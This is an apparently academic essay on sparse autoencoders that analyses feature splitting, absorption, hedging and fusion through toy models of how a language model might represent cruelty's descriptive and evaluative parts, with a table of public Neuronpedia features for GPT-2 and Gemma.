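One of the novel features fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller dictionary, which fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", has a similarity to it of only 0.35. The weekday features belong to the other group. The smallest dictionary has a single weekday feature, while the dictionary with 49,152 features has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the single feature's direction is close to the average of theirs. If a cruelty feature splits this way, each new feature should keep whatever the kinds of cruelty have in common, which may well include the condemnation.

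Leask and colleagues also found features in the larger dictionaries that closely resemble several features in the smaller one, and seem to combine them. They illustrate why this might happen with an example of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two features fire on a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one fires. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and contribute one unit each, the single feature gives the same reconstruction with a total activity of √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the nine combinations, even though six features would describe the data more simply.

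This matters for thick concepts because it suggests that a larger dictionary can combine features as well as divide them into smaller parts. If a small dictionary had separate features for suffering and badness, a larger one might add a feature for the two together, which would look very much like a feature for cruelty. The coloured shapes are only an illustration, but Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large dictionary and showed that many of its features are combinations of simpler ones.

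Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyzes the limit of this process, assuming a penalty on total activity and an ideal encoder, which finds the best possible feature strengths for every token. Whenever two features fire on the same token, a single feature that points in the direction of their sum would give the same reconstruction with less activity. So if the number of features is unlimited, the loss has a minimum at which only one feature fires on each token, and every distinct direction in the data (measured from the bias) has its own feature. For example, on a token in a passage about a cruel French king, one feature would represent cruelty, Frenchness and kingship together. This is hard to reconcile with the conjecture about true features, at least if the true features are parts that recur in different combinations.

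Real dictionaries are far from this limit, but splitting can stop much earlier in simple cases. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes dictionaries trained on a network with a hidden layer of 64 neurons, which had learned three small logical tasks. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of that layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of features in use levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty ten times weaker, it kept growing at every size tested. The early levelling off is compatible with continued splitting in language models, because a network that solves three small tasks probably produces few distinct directions, while language is much more varied.

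### When a general feature stops firing

Instead of replacing a broad feature with narrower ones, a larger dictionary could keep the broad feature and add narrow ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that the broad feature then often doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, and a specific feature fires in its place. They called this absorption. For example, "cruelty" and "cruelty to animals" both apply to a man who kicks his dog, but only the feature for "cruelty to animals" might fire.

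"A is for Absorption" studies feature splitting and absorption with a task whose answers are easy to check. The prompt shows a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and the model has to give that word's first letter. The paper trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the letter from the activation vector at the new word's token. It then looks for the SAE feature closest to each probe.

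In one dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2, the best feature for words that start with S worked fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms). But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the S feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much information about the first letter.

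To check that the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, which affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction and repeated the test, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore taken over representing the first letter, though a reader could not tell this from its label.

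A toy model shows that this can happen even if the underlying features are simple. Chanin and colleagues gave four underlying features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first occurred with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.05. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them exactly. They then made the second underlying feature occur only when the first did, as "short" occurs only when a word starts with S, but kept its overall frequency the same. The SAE's general feature now fired only when the first underlying feature occurred without the second. When both occurred, only the specific feature fired, and its direction was the sum of the two underlying features' directions.

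The sparsity penalty explains the change. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Chanin and colleagues proved that, for a certain family of encoders and decoders, the reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the average activity of the two features is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}}$$

In the toy model, *p*(both) is 0.05 and *p*(general only) is 0.20, so the average activity falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. The proof allows the combined direction to be longer than the others. If every direction must have length one, the combined feature has to fire at √2, but the average activity still falls to about 0.27, so absorption doesn't depend on the extra length.

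Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares solutions within a single family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's more general analysis implies that at any optimum of the loss, even a local one, no feature fires only when another does. For example, the dictionary can't contain both a feature for all dogs and a feature for labradors. It can have features for the separate breeds, which is splitting, or features for labradors and for all other dogs, which is absorption. In this sense, absorption is splitting in which one of the new features covers the remaining cases.

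Dorrell checked 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, about 14 million pairs, and found no pair in which one feature fired only when the other did on text like the SAE's training data. Some such pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. This matters for studying cruelty with artificial stories, because two features may be related differently in those stories than in the training text.

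A weaker version of the effect can occur without a strict hierarchy. In another toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the specific underlying feature occur without the general one 5% of the time. The general SAE feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. Cruelty and badness may be related in roughly this way, since people nearly always treat cruel acts as bad. A badness feature that fires weakly on cruelty would therefore not show that the model represents cruelty as only slightly bad.

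Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single specific feature clearly activates in its place. They also found ordinary splitting, such as one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lowercase l. They consider this less of a problem, because both features are easy to find and together cover the letter. With absorption, someone who looks only at the general feature will miss an unpredictable set of cases.

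### Properties that come in degrees

Valence is a matter of degree, unlike whether a word starts with S. Forgetting to put a friend on a guest list may be slightly cruel, while torture is extremely cruel. When a property varies continuously, larger dictionaries can divide its range into ever smaller pieces.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) demonstrated this with SAEs trained on points around a circle. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a model represents the values of one property. Four features can reconstruct the circle fairly well. With 8 or 24, each feature fires on a shorter arc, and the loss keeps falling slightly until there are dozens of features. Dividing a manifold among features in this way is called tiling.

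Tiling could use up features that would otherwise represent other properties. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million features for data in which the most common property could be tiled and all the others were either present or absent. When tiling that property with more features kept reducing the loss for long enough, the dictionary represented only about 3 million properties, because most of its features were used on the most common one.

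But the circle is a special case, since all its points are equally far from the centre. When the distance varied in further experiments, as it would if distance represented how strongly a property was present, the SAEs stopped using additional features once they had about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and they leave open whether tiling is a problem for dictionaries trained on real models. If tiling were common, many features should have almost the same direction as a neighbour, but they found few such features in several dictionaries for Gemma 2.

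Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, from a language model, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and examined how the SAEs represent days, years, colours and temperatures, among other things. Many features responded to a limited part of the range and overlapped with their neighbours. But some parts of the range had more features than they needed, and features with narrow and broad ranges fired together. Bhalla and colleagues call this "dilution", and it means that a single feature gives a poor idea of the whole property.

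They therefore looked for groups of features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another, and found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. Similarity of direction, which most comparisons of dictionaries use, didn't reliably identify these groups. Political bias is probably the closest of these properties to valence, since it is also graded and people have strong opinions about it. No published evidence shows that valence itself is tiled.

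The features we should expect depend on the shape of valence in the model. If it is a straight line from bad to good, it gets at most two features, according to Dorrell's analysis. It gets one if more than half of all tokens are at one end of the scale, and otherwise two that point in opposite directions. Even a cluster of extreme cases doesn't get its own feature. If the line is curved, or if other things change along with the degree of badness, there could be separate features for mild, serious and extreme wrongs. A larger dictionary might then have features for harshness, cruelty and sadism that differ mainly in degree. The feature for extreme wrongs would only represent the upper end of one scale of badness, but we could easily mistake it for an evaluative component that had separated from cruelty.

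### What a split by component would look like

In nearly all of these examples, a broad feature gives way to features for different instances, such as letters and digits or Monday and Tuesday. The closest example to a split by component is the set of year features that Bhalla and colleagues found. Some respond to the last digit and others carry information about the decade, so 1987 can activate both a feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s, which are two components of the same year. But Bhalla and colleagues did not show that these features came from a single feature in a smaller dictionary, so this is not an observed case of splitting.

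If a cruelty feature did split by component, the new features would have to fire on the same tokens. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's report suggested checking whether the features that replace an old one often fire together or almost never do. Firing together wouldn't be enough to show a split by component, because kinds of cruelty can also overlap. A passage about the boy who pulls the legs off a frog could activate features for cruelty to animals and for cruelty by children, and neither is a component of cruelty. Each component's feature would also have to fire without the other in some passages, as with the dentist and the tax fraud.

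A cruelty feature could split into kinds of cruelty or into suffering and badness, and only the pattern of firing distinguishes the two splits. In the first case, the old direction should be close to an average of the new ones, as it is for weekdays. In the second, it should be close to a weighted sum of the directions for suffering and badness. An average is itself a weighted sum, so both splits can produce the same geometry.

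This also means the published proportions may hide some splits by component. Suppose a fused cruelty feature is three parts description to one part evaluation, and the two directions are perpendicular. Its cosine similarity would be 0.95 with the descriptive direction but only 0.32 with the evaluative one. If the smaller dictionary had no closer match, stitching with the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2 would classify the descriptive feature as a finer version of the old one and the evaluative feature as novel.

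## What does sparse training do to a concept that both describes and evaluates?

The loss of a sparse autoencoder depends only on activation vectors, so if we assume what the vectors for a thick concept look like, we can calculate which dictionary has the lowest loss. Let **d** and **v** be perpendicular unit vectors, with **d** representing inflicting suffering and **v** representing badness. Suppose the activation vector is **d** + **v** when a writer uses "cruel" to condemn someone. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the bias to zero and ignore everything else the model represents at that token.

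These results are derived from a toy model rather than observed in trained dictionaries. No published study has shown that a language model represents cruelty in this way.

### One word with two ingredients

A dictionary with separate features for **d** and **v** reconstructs the vector exactly, with an L0 of 2 and a total strength of 2. As in the blue square example, a single fused feature along **d** + **v** also reconstructs it exactly, by firing at √2, or about 1.41. The fused feature therefore incurs a lower penalty, whether the penalty is on the number of firing features or on their strength.

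Till (2024) had already made the general point in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, arguing that the strength penalty may produce features for common combinations rather than for their parts. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) then found such features in SAEs trained on simple artificial data based on the idea of combining shapes with colours.

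But people sometimes use "cruel" without condemning anything, for example when they explain which moves count as cruel in a role-playing game. Suppose 5% of uses are neutral in this way and contain only the vector **d**. With separate features, the average L0 is now 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95. If the dictionary also has a fused feature, that feature fires alone on condemning uses and the feature for **d** fires alone on neutral ones. The average L0 is then 1.0, and the average strength falls from 1.95 to 1.39. The feature for **v** is still needed for things that are bad without being cruel, such as tax fraud.

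So the larger dictionary keeps the fused feature for cruelty intact and also has a feature for cruelty without condemnation. This neutral feature doesn't activate when "cruel" is used to condemn, which is where a separation would matter. Someone who found it might well label it "suffering" and wrongly conclude that the description had separated from the evaluation.

An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. The neutral feature needs the encoder vector **d** − **v**, which gives 1 on a neutral use and 0 on a condemning one. The fused feature needs √2(**d** + **v**) with a threshold of √2, so that it fires at √2 when both **d** and **v** are present and doesn't fire when only one is.

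Suppose the dictionary has room for only two of the three features. One must be **v**, which is needed for tax fraud, and the other can be either **d** or the fused feature. Choosing the fused feature leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each neutral use, or 0.025 on average over all uses of "cruel", but each condemning use then needs one feature fewer. With a penalty of λ per firing feature, the fused feature gives the lower loss when 0.95λ exceeds 0.025, which means any λ above about 0.026. This threshold is low mainly because neutral uses are rare. If half of all uses were neutral, λ would have to exceed 0.5.

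Suffering without blame is common elsewhere, though, as in medical writing, so a small dictionary may already have a feature for **d**. The next feature added could then be either a fused feature or one for a direction the dictionary doesn't yet represent. The fused feature lowers the loss by λ on each condemning use, while a feature for a new direction of length one lowers it by 1 − λ each time that direction occurs. If λ is 0.1, the fused feature is the better addition once condemning uses of "cruel" are more than nine times as common as the most common unrepresented direction. Larger dictionaries already cover the common directions, so they should eventually reach this point. On these assumptions, the representation of cruelty could change from separate features to a fused one as the dictionary grows.

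The argument assumes a fixed ratio of condemnation to description. If the vector is **d** + *t***v**, where *t* varies with how harshly the writer judges, a fused feature alone leaves a squared error of (1 − *t*)²/2. With λ at 0.1, this error is smaller than the penalty for firing another feature as long as *t* is between about 0.55 and 1.45. Outside that range two features should fire, and the type of penalty then matters. A penalty on the number of active features is the same for **d** and **v** as for the fused feature plus a correction, but a penalty on activation strength is still lower with the fused feature (1.21 rather than 1.5 when *t* is 0.5).

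The extended experiments in *A is for Absorption* show corrections of this kind. Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general underlying feature in their toy model. The general SAE feature fired at only 0.22 when both underlying features were present at full strength, and it didn't fire at all when the general underlying feature dropped to 0.75. If badness behaves the same way, a badness feature that fires weakly on "cruel" may represent only how much the condemnation in that use of the word differs from the usual amount.

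### Many vices that share one badness

Cruelty is not the only vice. Suppose there are *n* equally common vices, each with its own description **d**ᵢ, perpendicular to the others, and that all of them share **v**. If the dictionary has room for only one feature for all of them, which direction should it have? By symmetry, it should contain every description to the same degree, so it has the form **v** + *c*(**d**₁ + … + **d**ₙ). The squared length it captures on each token is

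$$\frac{(1+c)^2}{1+nc^2}$$

which is largest when *c* = 1/*n*. The best single feature is therefore **v** plus 1/*n* of each description. With ten vices, its cosine similarity is 0.95 with badness but only 0.10 with the description of cruelty. We would probably label it "bad trait".

With *k* features (*k* ≤ *n*), the lowest possible average error is 1 − *k*/*n*, which a dictionary can reach with one feature firing per token. The table compares dictionaries for ten vices, where each token has a squared length of 2.

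| Dictionary | Number of features | Average squared error | L0 | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general "bad trait" feature | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Four fused vices, plus a general feature for the other six | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Badness and four descriptions | 5 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| Ten fused vices | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Badness and nine descriptions | 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
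| Badness and ten descriptions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

At 5 and 10 features, the fused dictionary has a lower error and a lower L0 than the one with separate ingredients. An eleventh feature allows complete separation, but separating the ingredients doubles L0 without reducing the error. As the dictionary grows, fused features for particular vices should therefore replace a general feature for bad traits, which is a split by case. The general direction is exactly the average of the ten vectors **v** + **d**ᵢ, so it should be related to the fused features much as GPT-2's single weekday feature is related to its Monday and Tuesday features.

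Several other arrangements do equally well at intermediate sizes. Five features that each cover two vices also have an error of 0.5 and an L0 of 1, so the toy model doesn't predict which vices get their own feature first. In a real model, vices with similar descriptions would presumably share a feature for longer.

Unlike separating colour from shape, which takes six features instead of nine, separating the descriptions of vices from their evaluation saves no features. Ten vices need ten fused features or eleven separate ones, because all the descriptions share one evaluation. If people praised each trait about as often as they condemned it, there would be twenty fused features or twelve separate ones. Nearly everyone condemns cruelty, which removes one of the main reasons to represent the condemnation separately.

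The slight contamination of the "bad trait" feature is an example of what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. An SAE that is too small to represent two correlated underlying features separately mixes part of one into its feature for the other. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained SAEs with a single feature on data with two underlying features. In one experiment, the general underlying feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and the specific one occurred on a fifth of those and nowhere else. The SAE's feature contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. The calculation used above for the vices gives a ratio of 0.24 for this case.

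Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in larger ones. *Feature Hedging* plots the loss of a single learned feature against its direction. The minimum lies between the general direction and the combination of the general and specific directions, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't move that minimum. The penalty helps only when the specific feature can also occur without the general one, because a learned feature that mixes the two then fires on inputs where it shouldn't. Suffering does occur without wrongdoing, so a strong enough penalty could keep suffering out of a small dictionary's badness feature.

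If two underlying features tend to exclude each other, hedging mixes a negative amount of one into the learned feature for the other. A badness feature in a small dictionary might therefore contain some of the descriptive content of cruelty and point slightly away from that of kindness. It would look like a single scale from good to bad, even if the model had no such scale.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. They checked how far the old directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with a copy trained without the additions. At layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case, adding a feature for style sheets in web pages removed part of the new feature's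 direction from an older feature for a more general HTML attribute. A "bad trait" feature should likewise lose part of the cruelty direction when cruelty gets its own feature.

### When one badness feature is enough

So far each token has involved one vice, and the number of features has determined how specific the dictionary can be. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when several specific concepts from one family are active at once. In its model, each child concept has the direction **v** + α**r**ᵢ, where **v** is the parent direction, **r**ᵢ is what distinguishes the child, and α is the size of that distinctive part. If cruelty is a child of badness, **r**ᵢ is the descriptive part of cruelty, and α = 1 gives the toy model above.

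Suppose that *k* children are active. If a feature fires for each of them, the reconstruction is exact and costs λ*k*. If a single parent feature fires, the penalty is only λ, but the distinctive parts are lost, which adds an error of α²*k*. The parent alone is cheaper when λ is above

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, a villain in a novel may be cruel, greedy and cowardly, and the vector at the end of the description may represent all three vices. With α = 1, one badness feature gives a lower loss than three fused ones if λ exceeds 1.5. When cruelty is the only vice, as with the single word "cruel", *k* is 1 and the fused feature always gives the lower loss, because its loss is λ and the parent's is λ + α².

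Neither option separates cruelty's description from its evaluation, because the child features already contain **v**. A full separation, with one badness feature and one feature per description, would incur a penalty of λ(*k* + 1), which is always larger than the penalty for the fused features, though the difference matters less as *k* grows. The villain, for example, would need four features instead of three.

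The evidence that trained dictionaries follow the boundary is mixed. In artificial data, the predicted change occurred within 15% of the boundary in all 30 settings, but this test compared the losses directly and so mostly checked the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on such data, 12 of 16 settings matched the prediction to within one step in the number of features allowed to fire. They also tested public dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of nouns such as fruits. The planned measure correlated with the theory in the wrong direction (+0.41), largely because the families differed in size. A measure they developed afterwards correlated in the right direction on new families (−0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11).

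These predictions required using the number of members in a family in place of the number active at once. Apples and pears also share a category rather than an evaluation. So the boundary is useful for comparing losses in a toy model of vices, but we can't use it to predict the λ at which a real dictionary would stop distinguishing cruelty from greed.

### Counting bits instead of features

The simplicity of a description can also be measured by its length in bits instead of by L0. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary with the minimum description length, meaning the fewest bits needed to communicate the feature activations at a given accuracy. Specifying which features fired takes more bits when there are more features to choose from, so this criterion penalizes dictionaries that achieve a low L0 by having many specialized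 features. In SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, which are of little use for describing other digits.

The proposal includes a toy model that we can apply to cruelty. Let A and B be two properties that are either present or absent. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or it can have three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and A-and-B. The three-feature version always has a lower L0. Its description length, however, is

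$$H(p_{A\text{ only}})+H(p_{B\text{ only}})+H(p_{A\text{ and }B})$$

compared with *H*(*p*_A) + *H*(*p*_B) for the separate features. Here *p* is the probability that a feature fires, and *H*(*p*) is the average number of bits needed to say whether it did. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the separate features have the shorter description when A and B are nearly independent, and the three-feature version does when they are strongly correlated.

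Suppose cruelty's descriptive content is present on one token in 1,000 and badness on one in 100. If the two were independent, separate features would take very slightly fewer bits per token than a version with a fused feature. But if badness is also present on 95% of the tokens with the descriptive content, the separate features take 0.0922 bits per token and the fused version takes 0.0861, about 7% less. At these frequencies, the fused version takes fewer bits once that overlap reaches somewhere between 2% and 3%. The frequencies are invented, but the break-even point is so low that the conclusion doesn't depend much on them.

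Description length is supposed to prevent dictionaries from adding needless combinations. It would prevent a combined feature for blue squares, if colour and shape are unrelated, but not one for cruelty, whose description and evaluation nearly always go together. Using this criterion instead of L0 would therefore not separate the two parts of such a thick concept. However, the calculation counts only whether features fire. If the harshness of the condemnation varies a lot, a single activation strength can't represent it, and the advantage of a combined feature shrinks.

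A different kind of code could keep a general badness feature active. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider "animal" and "bird", where it is more efficient to specify first whether there is an animal and only then whether it is a bird. A code could likewise specify first whether something is bad and then whether it is cruel. With the frequencies above, this saves almost nothing compared with separate features for "cruel" and "bad but not cruel", but it does include a badness feature that fires on cruelty, which an SAE trained for low L0 tends not to have.

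### Moving badness between directions

Suppose we find two features that both fire on "cruel", one for badness and one that seems specific to cruelty. We might want to measure how much condemnation the cruelty feature contains. But if badness fires whenever cruelty does, its direction doesn't have a unique answer. For any number μ,

$$b\,\mathbf{v}+c\,\mathbf{d}=(b+\mu c)\,\mathbf{v}+c\,(\mathbf{d}-\mu\mathbf{v})$$

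where *b* and *c* are the strengths of the badness and cruelty features. The left side has a purely descriptive cruelty direction. On the right, the cruelty direction contains −μ**v**, and the badness feature fires more or less strongly to compensate. To check the identity, multiply out the right side: μ*c***v** appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use it to explain why the directions of parent and child features are not unique, even when we can tell on which inputs each of them fires.

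On a token where *b* and *c* are both 1, the badness feature fires at 2 when μ = 1. The cruelty direction is then **d** − **v**, which seems to represent approval of cruelty. When μ = −½, badness fires at ½ and the cruelty direction is **d** + ½**v**. When μ = −1, badness doesn't fire and the cruelty feature is fully fused. As μ goes from 1 to −1, the cosine similarity between the cruelty and badness directions rises from −0.71 to 0.71, but the reconstruction stays the same.

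The penalty decides between these equivalent dictionaries. After rescaling the cruelty direction to length one, the total strength on this token is

$$1+\mu+\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$$

The total strength of the firing features is 3.41 at μ = 1, 2 at μ = 0, and 1.41 at μ = −1. It falls steadily as μ falls, so a penalty on strength favours as much fusion as possible. A penalty on the number of firing features is the same for every μ above −1, where two features fire, and halves at μ = −1, where only one does. It therefore favours complete fusion if that is available, but otherwise does not depend on how much badness the cruelty direction contains.

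The data limit how far badness can move into the cruelty direction. Feature strengths can't be negative, so *b* + μ*c* must be at least zero on every token. If the least condemning use of "cruel" has 0.3 units of badness for each unit of description, μ can't go below −0.3 without causing errors. A strength penalty would then put exactly 0.3 units of **v** into the cruelty direction. The proof in *A is for Absorption* assumes that both features always have strength 1, which allows complete fusion. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be arbitrarily stronger than the parent, so in their theory badness can move out of the cruelty direction but not into it.

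Neutral uses impose an even stricter limit because they contain no badness. On a neutral use, a positive μ requires the badness feature to fire although nothing is bad, and a negative μ leaves condemnation in the reconstruction that wasn't in the activation. With enough neutral uses, the best choice is therefore μ = 0. If they are rare, as in the 5% example, they may add less to the training loss than fusion removes. If there are none and the ratio of description to condemnation never varies, only the sum **d** + **v** occurs, and no method that uses only activations can recover its parts.

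The choice of μ would also affect experiments on the model. Switching off the cruelty feature removes only the description if μ = 0, but it also removes the condemnation if μ = −1. Two researchers with equally accurate dictionaries could therefore get opposite results from the same experiment on the same model.

### Fused features and fused concepts

Two language models could produce the same activations on the word "cruel" in different ways. One computes separately that an act inflicts suffering and that it is bad, and adds **d** and **v** to its activations. The other has learned a single direction for cruelty, which happens to equal **d** + **v**, and never represents the two parts separately. If the rest of their activations also match, an SAE trained on either model has the same loss and learns the same dictionary. A fused feature may therefore reflect the SAE's training objective rather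 than how the model represents cruelty, so it gives little support to the inseparabilist view that description and evaluation are one thing.

This suggests changing the objective, for example by varying how many features may fire, and checking whether the feature changes. Peng and colleagues describe a family with a parent, "pet", and two children, "dog" and "cat". With one feature for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each child. With two features, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". With three, the dictionary can represent all three concepts separately if enough features may fire on each input. The toy model of vices has the same first two stages but then keeps the fused features, because its penalty falls with every reduction in L0 and the ratio of badness to description is fixed.

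Peng and colleagues found a similar sequence in SAEs for an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. A dictionary of 512 features had a general feature for words that begin with "a". With 2,048 features, the closest match to it fired on only 24% of the "ab" cases, and a feature for "ab" contained part of the general direction. With 131,072 features, a general feature again fired on at least 93% of the cases in each of the four groups they list. But the larger dictionaries also used more active features per text, and the temporary drop in the general feature's coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many. Tight sparsity, rather than dictionary size, may therefore have been the main reason the "ab" feature contained part of the general direction.

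The type of sparsity constraint also matters. These SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each text and don't otherwise penalize firing. If that number is high enough, fusing two features has no advantage. If it is too low, fusing them frees a slot for another feature. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, each input contained an average of 2.14 underlying features but the SAE could use only 2 on average, and absorption appeared even without a penalty on feature strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) concludes more generally that SAEs mix features when their L0 is too low, and that this is true of most SAEs in use. If so, public dictionaries may contain more fused cruelty features than the models' activations require.

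Other objectives penalize fusion more directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes that reconstruction error and sparsity don't directly discourage features that blend several concepts, and adds a penalty for directions that a second SAE can rebuild from a few others. Matryoshka SAEs instead require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations alone, which increases the loss if a general feature stops firing on special cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that if this keeps a pure parent direction in the dictionary, a feature for a child's distinctive part should fire whenever λ is below α². For cruelty, this would produce the split by component that ordinary training discourages, even though the activations are the same.

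But the first part of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a small dictionary, so hedging should mix some of each vice's description into the SAE's badness feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that absorption and hedging roughly cancelled out in a toy model when they gave the first part a quarter of the usual weight. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance the two for every feature. Whether such an SAE learned a clean badness feature would therefore depend partly on how well the researcher chose the weights.

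All these calculations compare the lowest possible losses, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 underlying features in 64 dimensions, where up to half of the features could occur only together with a particular other feature. In the simplest case, with two such features, the best dictionary in theory merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged any pair, and none recovered all the underlying features. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but 10 to 28 times as many features fired as in the true description, and most underlying features had no close match. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

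These SAEs were of the basic design, and their data had up to eight underlying features active at once on average, far more than in the toy models where absorption appeared, so SAEs for language models may not fail in the same way. But the result does show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well with features that are neither fused nor separate. The direction **d** + **v** has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its parts, and many of the badly matched directions in this experiment were about as similar to the nearest underlying feature. A cruelty feature with a similarity of 0.7 to a badness direction could therefore combine description and evaluation, or it could mix badness with many things unrelated to cruelty.

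## Which features for cruelty, generosity and vice do public dictionaries contain?

The features in trained dictionaries are easiest to look up on Neuronpedia. Some of the features there are specific to cruelty, generosity or arrogance. Others cover bad traits in general, and others respond to a topic, such as the treatment of animals, whether cruel or kind.

The table gives each feature's number so that readers can find its page. A language model wrote each label. The layer number refers to the activations just before that layer for GPT-2 small, and just after it for the Gemma models. Neuronpedia measured most of the densities on about 3.1 million tokens, so the rarest feature in the table fired on about 160 of them.

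| Kind | Model, layer and feature number | Dictionary size | Label | Some of the tokens it promotes most | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned), layer 9, no. 45063 | 131,072 | terms related to ruthlessness or cruelty | ruthless, cruel, brutal | 0.015% |
| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 1, no. 5476 | 24,576 | mentions of acts of cruelty | cruelty, inflicted, brutality, humane | 0.009% |
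| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 2, no. 1663 | 24,576 | references to cruelty and inhumanity | cruel, irony, torment, injustice | 0.005% |
| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 6, no. 8301 | 24,576 | terms related to cruelty and inhumane treatment | cruelty, Animal, inflicted, inhuman | 0.037% |
| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 0, no. 9052 | 24,576 | words related to generosity | generous, charitable, lavish, forgiving | 0.024% |
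| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 7, no. 9155 | 24,576 | references to generosity and kindness | kindness, gifts, generous, gesture | 0.125% |
| Specific | GPT-2 small, layer 2, no. 5194 | 24,576 | descriptions of arrogant and narcissistic behaviors | arrogance, narcissistic, smug | 0.036% |
| General | GPT-2 small, layer 10, no. 23746 | 24,576 | negative adjectives describing behavior or personality traits | narcissistic, greedy, lazy, cowardly, selfish | 0.471% |
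| General | GPT-2 small, layer 11, no. 8776 | 24,576 | negative descriptions of individuals or groups | arrogant, incompetent, selfish, dishonest | 0.265% |
| General | GPT-2 small, layer 0, no. 3015 | 24,576 | negative adjectives and insults | pathetic, worthless, stupidity, pointless | 0.090% |
| General | Gemma 2B (first generation, instruction-tuned), layer 12, no. 2166 | 16,384 | words related to negative personality traits | ego, selfish, vanity, pride | 0.197% |
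| Topic | Gemma 2 2B, layer 8, no. 4065 | 16,384 | specific references to animal welfare and ethical considerations in research | cruelty, atrocities, inhuman, humane | 0.430% |
| Topic | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 23408 | 24,576 | terminology related to animal welfare and cruelty | cruelty, humane, animals, slaughter | 0.095% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 656 | 1,536 | phrases related to domestic violence and work-related health issues | disease, violence, corruption, theft | 4.125% |
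| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 421 | 1,536 | positive character traits and ethical values | -fulness, -lessness, -worthiness | 2.767% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 2381 | 3,072 | words related to personal qualities, attitudes, and beliefs | -lessness, -fulness, -worthiness | 1.499% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 5403 | 6,144 | actions related to physical violence and assault | stretched, gently, clenched, zipper | 1.052% |
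| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 1218 | 12,288 | violent and brutal acts or crimes | numb, stretched, swollen, clenched | 0.642% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 5747 | 24,576 | terms related to different forms and examples of violence | minorities, civilians, women, innocent | 0.127% |
| Size series | GPT-2 small, layer 8, no. 11804 | 24,576 | acts of violence and conflict | unsuspecting, unarmed, helpless | 0.225% |
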